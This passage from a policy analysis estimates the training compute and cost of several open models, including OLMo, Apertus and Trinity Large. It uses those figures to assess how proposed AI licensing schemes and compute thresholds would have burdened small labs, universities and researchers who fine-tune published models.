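Training compute for each of these models, in floating-point operations, is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, so the calculation uses only its active parameters.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international group of researchers | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
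| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle | March 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | July 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee, a small American company | January 2026 | 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |

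The figure for SmolLM3 comes from *ÜberWeb* (2026), which includes the same calculation for a dozen small open models. The parameter and token counts for Trinity Large come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

None of the five passes even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Apertus is the largest. *Apertus* (2025) gives a total of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly higher than the table's figure because it counts the model's operations in more detail. The compute licence would have applied only if the developers had used about 15 times as much computing power.

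Apertus also shows that training computing power is only loosely related to ability. By the same formula, it took about twice as much computing power to train as DeepSeek-V3, but it scores roughly 70% on MMLU, compared with 88.5% for V3.

Ai2's next large model, Olmo 3 32B, came out in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the work took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished "Think" version, which reasons before it answers. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could have done about 2 × 10^24 operations in that time. The real total is probably lower, because the 56 days include evaluations and interruptions.

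Public supercomputers can handle bigger models than these. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes a model with 220 billion parameters on Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. When the researchers went from 384 of Aurora's processor units to 12,288, they kept about 90% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given. But the model's name, Mula-220B-A10B, suggests that only 10 billion parameters are active, in which case it would have to be trained on nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP.

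Most university projects are much smaller. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) estimates that training a Portuguese model with about a billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the lowest threshold in the three test cases. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of March 2024. Companies alone had made 71 of them, universities two and government institutions two, while companies and universities had made the other six together.

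Universities have few chips of their own. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Stanford's natural language processing group had fewer than 70. Even if all of them had been H100s used for nothing else, the group would have needed more than a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. A group with eight H100s would need about ten years.

A lot of useful research needs no more than that. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s or fewer, and nine required almost no training. These figures leave out failed experiments, so the researchers used more computing power than Barnett counted, though they could probably have managed with less. A licence for large models would not have covered most of this work.

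That could change, because the computing power behind such improvements has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Barnett. At that rate, a typical paper would use 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But that total covers all the experiments in a paper, and the tiered permit counts only the final training run of each model, so a group could spread 10^24 FLOP across fifty small models without having to register any of them.

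### What each licence would have required

OLMo 2 32B would not have needed a capability licence, because it was weaker than the original GPT-4. Under the tiered permit, it was just large enough to count as medium-concern, so Ai2 would have had to register its training plan and test the model every month, but would not have needed a permit. The model scored about 75% on MMLU, so if the bill's benchmarks were about as hard, it would have stayed below the 80% score at which a permit is required.

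Ai2 would have had to guess its model's final benchmark scores on the registration form because, according to Mowshowitz, developers have to give them before training the model.

An official would probably have required a capability licence for Olmo 3, because the Think version scores about 85% on MMLU, close to the original GPT-4's 86.4%, and is far better than GPT-4 at mathematics. Under the tiered permit, Ai2 would have had to stop training when the model reached 80% and apply for permits. Arcee would have had to do the same two months later, since a preview version of Trinity Large scored about 87%.

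| Model | Capability licence | Compute licence | Tiered permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical university model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| BLOOM | Exempt (released before the test date) | Exempt | Exempt |
| OLMo 2 32B | Nothing | Nothing | Registration and monthly tests |
| Apertus 70B | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, because the developers trained it in Switzerland and it scores below 80% |
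| Olmo 3 32B Think | Probably a licence before release | Nothing | Registration, monthly tests, then permits |
| Trinity Large | Probably a licence before release | Nothing | Registration, monthly tests, then permits |

The tiered permit consists of four separate permits, which would have been awkward for both American labs. Arcee could perhaps have left the hardware permit to the company that rented it the chips, but it would still have needed the other three. Both labs also publish their weights, and Mowshowitz thought open-weight models would fail most of the deployment criteria. Ai2, unlike most labs, also publishes its training data and code. A strict panel could have refused Olmo 3 on these grounds, even though companies had been selling more capable models for over a year.

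### Whether they could have afforded it

Registration and monthly tests would have cost very little. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, or roughly 10 million tokens if each comes with a few worked examples. Processing them with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is about half an hour on one H100 and costs around a dollar. A model that reasons at length would take longer, but Ai2 runs tests like these during training anyway. The whole Olmo 3 project took 56 days, so it would have needed only two monthly tests.

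The paperwork would have cost more. A rough guide is the Commerce Department's estimate that President Biden's reporting rule would take each company 333 hours a year, about two months of one person's work. Even at $500 an hour, the price of an outside lawyer, that comes to $167,000. Ai2 puts the computing cost of Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, so the paperwork would have added 6% to that. Ai2 would surely still have gone ahead.

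Permits are much more expensive. At the middle estimate of $10 million a year, a licence would have cost Ai2 more than three times as much as the computing for Olmo 3. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to a project led by Ai2 to build open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, and a licence could have taken a third of it at the middle estimate, or 5% at the low estimate of $1.5 million. Ai2 has other funds and could probably have paid either amount, but at the middle estimate it might have trained fewer models.

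Arcee would have found a licence harder to afford than any of the five entrants. It had reportedly raised about $50 million and spent $20 million of it developing the Trinity models. If a licence causes serious difficulty once its yearly cost reaches 10% of the money a company has raised, Arcee's limit was $5 million a year. It could have paid the low estimate, but the middle estimate was $10 million a year, twice its limit. At the middle estimate, Arcee would have needed a rich partner, a cheaper licence or a model too weak to require one.

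A university would have struggled even more with a $10 million bill, but it would rarely have had a model that needed a permit, because the cost of training had already kept most universities out. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), by the team that prepared the Swiss supercomputer for Apertus, attributes their absence to the cost of hardware and the difficulty of the engineering. The team had to fix slow storage and unstable connections between chips before the machine could train a large model reliably. At the same price and efficiency as above, the computing for Apertus would have cost about $9.5 million.

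The burden would therefore have fallen on the few organisations in between, which could afford to train a fairly capable model but had little money to spare for dealing with officials and auditors. They are easy to overlook because they are few, but they make most of the models whose training data anyone can inspect.

### Researchers who build on other people's models

A licence could also have hurt researchers who never train a large model themselves. Most academic groups start from someone else's published model and either study it or *fine-tune* it, which means they train it a little further on their own data. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or $27 of chip time. Training Olmo 3 cost about 100,000 times as much.

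These groups depend on what other developers release. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recommends that researchers use fully open models, which come with their training data and code, but says there are few of them. One well-known example is Pythia, a set of 16 models that the non-profit EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. EleutherAI also published copies from different stages of training, so researchers can see when a model developed a particular behavior. But non-profits will find it hard to match companies' training budgets, so the paper treats ordinary open-weight models as a good start.

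These groups would have kept access to all of the entrants' open-weight models under the compute licence. DeepSeek, Mistral and nearly everyone else who published weights trained their models with well below 10^26 FLOP.

The other two licences could have caused a shortage. If officials had refused to license DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large 2, or had taken a year to decide, American researchers would have had to rely on weaker models and on those released before 2024, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Researchers in Zurich or Beijing could have kept using the new ones.

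The shortage would have developed slowly under the tiered permit. Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of their 81 large models were available to download. Of those, 86%, or about 33, had taken between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train and were therefore low-concern, and the rest were mostly old enough to be exempt. But developers soon began training small models on far more data. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single chip, but *ÜberWeb* calculates that its training took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit that excluded nearly every downloadable model in early 2024 would have applied to some of the smallest ones a year later.

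Because the tiered permit also covers possession of weights, researchers could have broken the law without training a model from scratch. According to Mowshowitz, using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. "Improving" might well include fine-tuning, so a doctoral student who fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to answer chemistry questions could have broken the law. A prosecutor would probably have ignored the student, but the university's lawyers might have told the whole department not to use the model.

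Safety research would have been harder too. Simon Lermen and his colleagues needed the weights of Llama 2 to show how cheaply a user can undo a model's safety training. Researchers can study a closed model through a paid service if the company offers one, but they usually can't inspect the model's internals, and the company can end their access. An agency could have given universities permits to study weights that it wouldn't let anyone publish. None of the three test cases includes such permits, and the scheme would have depended on DeepSeek being willing to apply.

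These losses would have been much smaller if the agency had approved the models quickly. The open-weight models of 2024 could probably have met a standard that covered only catastrophic risks, so most researchers would only have had to wait for them.

### Falling costs and fixed thresholds

A threshold that applies only to the largest companies today might apply to a university in five years. *Certified Safe* warns that training a model with the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model cost over $150 million in 2024 but would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. It concludes that a regulator that never raised its threshold would eventually supervise "any actor with even a few chips".

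The projection comes from CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), written by Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It combines two trends. Developers find better methods, so the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Chips also improve, so the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a factor of about 1.4 a year. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about 3.7 each year. Starting from $155 million in 2024, that gives

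$155 million ÷ 3.7^4 ≈ $0.8 million in 2028

Barnett uses slightly different rates, a factor of 3 for methods and 1.3 for chips. These give $0.7 million, so the projection doesn't depend much on which set of rates is right. This is only a weak check, because both figures for methods seem to come from the same research at Epoch AI.

CNAS projected that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 would fall from $50 million in 2022 to $4 million in 2024. That was close to the actual cost of DeepSeek-V3, which beat GPT-4 at the end of 2024 and cost $5.6 million at rental prices. The projection looks too optimistic after that. Extending it to late 2025 gives a cost of under $1 million, but Ai2's Olmo 3, which was roughly as good as GPT-4, cost $2.75 million. However, Ai2 wasn't trying to match GPT-4 as cheaply as possible, and a developer with that aim might have spent much less.

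CNAS projected that by 2026 it would cost around $10 million to train a model as capable as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $13 million at $2 per GPU-hour. V4-Pro is very likely better than a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would have been, though nobody is known to have trained one that year. CNAS's projection of $1 million by 2028 is therefore plausible, give or take a year or two. That figure covers only the final training run, and a lab also has to pay for staff and failed experiments.

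**Cheaper models don't bring small labs under the compute licence.** *Certified Safe* treats two costs as one. The $1 million is the cost of matching the *abilities* of a 10^26 FLOP model. CNAS expects that to take only about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, because methods will have improved, so the developer wouldn't need a compute licence. Using 10^26 FLOP would still cost about $30 million in 2029, or about $42 million on Barnett's figure for chips, because only better chips lower that price. Eight H100s would take a thousand years to perform that much computation.

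Actual prices support the slower decline. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-4 implies a cost of around $100 million for 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the CNAS curve gives $111 million for that year. A fixed compute threshold would therefore have continued to exempt small labs through the 2020s. But it would also exempt any small lab whose model had become as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover.

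The capability licence has the opposite problem, because its threshold stays at GPT-4's level while costs fall. In 2023 only a few companies could have built such a model. Ai2 built one in late 2025 and Arcee did a couple of months later. If costs keep falling at anything like the projected rate, a well-funded university department could follow within a few years. The licence would then mostly affect labs far below the frontier, as critics feared.

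The tiered permit combines both effects. Using 10^24 FLOP cost about $1.4 million at 2025 prices and would cost around $600,000 by 2028 if chips improve at Barnett's rate, so more labs would have to register each year. The permit's 80% benchmark score would also get easier to reach.

This assumes that small labs can learn the new methods. CNAS points out that progress could slow if the leading companies stop publishing their research, or if regulation delays their models. A licensing regime might also protect incumbents, therefore, by slowing the spread of their discoveries.

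### Whether small labs should get easier terms

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon could do the same harm whether a corporation or a university trained it. A small lab might even be riskier, because it has fewer people to guard the weights or look for misuse, and Ai2, Arcee and the Swiss team all let anyone download their weights. On this view, a lab that can't afford to check whether its model is dangerous shouldn't release it, and exempting small labs would defeat the purpose of the licence.

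The argument is right about dangerous models, but small labs are rarely the first to build one. By the time Ai2 published Olmo 3, GPT-4 was more than two and a half years old, and anyone could download better models from Chinese companies. Olmo 3 probably gave criminals nothing they didn't already have. But if licensing had kept strong open-weight models off the market, the first small lab to publish one would have made a much bigger difference, and exempting small labs would have been much more dangerous.

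Supporters of licensing have suggested several ways to help small labs. The simplest is to exempt research. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities when they were doing academic research. A similar rule would cover a university that trained its own model, but not Ai2, which isn't a college. Exempting every non-profit or research organisation would be too broad, since OpenAI started as a non-profit research lab and Safe Superintelligence still has no product. A research exemption would also leave the public unprotected if an exempt university had poor security.

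The tiered permit's fast track helps only developers of specialised systems. Mowshowitz objects that the capability of the underlying system matters more than what the developer says it is for. He sees the case for leaving alone a company that fine-tunes an existing model to recommend products, but he would want more detail before accepting it, and he worries that developers could abuse the loophole. A fast track based on capability would avoid this problem, but it would not help Ai2 or Arcee, whose models are capable and general.

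Fee waivers are easy to give but don't help much. In the middle budget, fees are $500,000 of the $10 million, so a lab that paid none would still face 95% of the cost. Mowshowitz argues that any fee big enough to matter is already outrageous.

Subsidies could make a real difference. *Certified Safe* suggests using the fees that large companies pay to help small and new ones, and having the regulator work more closely with them. It therefore classes the burden on small firms as a "shallow" problem, meaning one that is easily solved, which seems too optimistic. Paying the middle budget for ten small labs would cost $100 million a year, twice what the cost estimates assumed for the whole agency. A regulator that depends on fees from the companies it supervises may also become reluctant to upset them, a risk that *Certified Safe* acknowledges. The FDA already gets slightly more than half of its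 $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products from such fees.

The agency could subsidize small labs more cheaply by testing their models itself. Internal tests and an outside evaluation of a 10^24 FLOP model would cost about $500,000 by The Future Society's figures, or 18% of what Olmo 3's computing cost. Government testers could reuse the same tests for every applicant and would probably do the work for less. The agency could hold every lab to the same standard this way, which addresses the worry about dangerous models better than an exemption does. But small labs would have to wait for the testers, and free testing would not help an open-weight model meet a rule that requires its developer to be able to switch it off.

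*Certified Safe* would also let the agency apply lighter rules to models that appear less risky, based partly on the company's history. This would do little for a first-time applicant, which has no history. If the agency gave more weight to a good record than to a small budget, the lighter rules would apply mostly to incumbents.

The last remedy is to raise the thresholds as the frontier moves, which Rahman and colleagues suggest for a regulator that wants to watch only the most advanced models. If a licence applied to any training run at least a tenth as big as the largest known one, the threshold in late 2026 would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates, over seven times as much as Apertus used. Small labs would stay exempt almost indefinitely, but the threshold would rise without the models below it becoming any less dangerous.

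CNAS therefore doesn't commit to raising or lowering the threshold. If models trained with 10^26 FLOP turn out to be harmless, the government can raise it. If they can help people make biological weapons, the government may have to lower it as methods improve, even though this would bring in smaller developers. The government could also leave the threshold where it is. CNAS expects that once the leading models use 10^28 FLOP, it will take about five years before anyone can match them with 10^26, so a fixed threshold would still cover most attempts to copy them for several years.

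Under the tiered permit, the head of the agency would have to review the thresholds for high-concern systems by 1 September each year and correct any that were no longer adequate. Mowshowitz noticed that the agency would have to tighten a threshold that had become too weak but not relax one that had become unnecessary, and he wanted the review to cover both. Without that change, Ai2 and Arcee could have continued to need permits for models that nobody considered dangerous any more.
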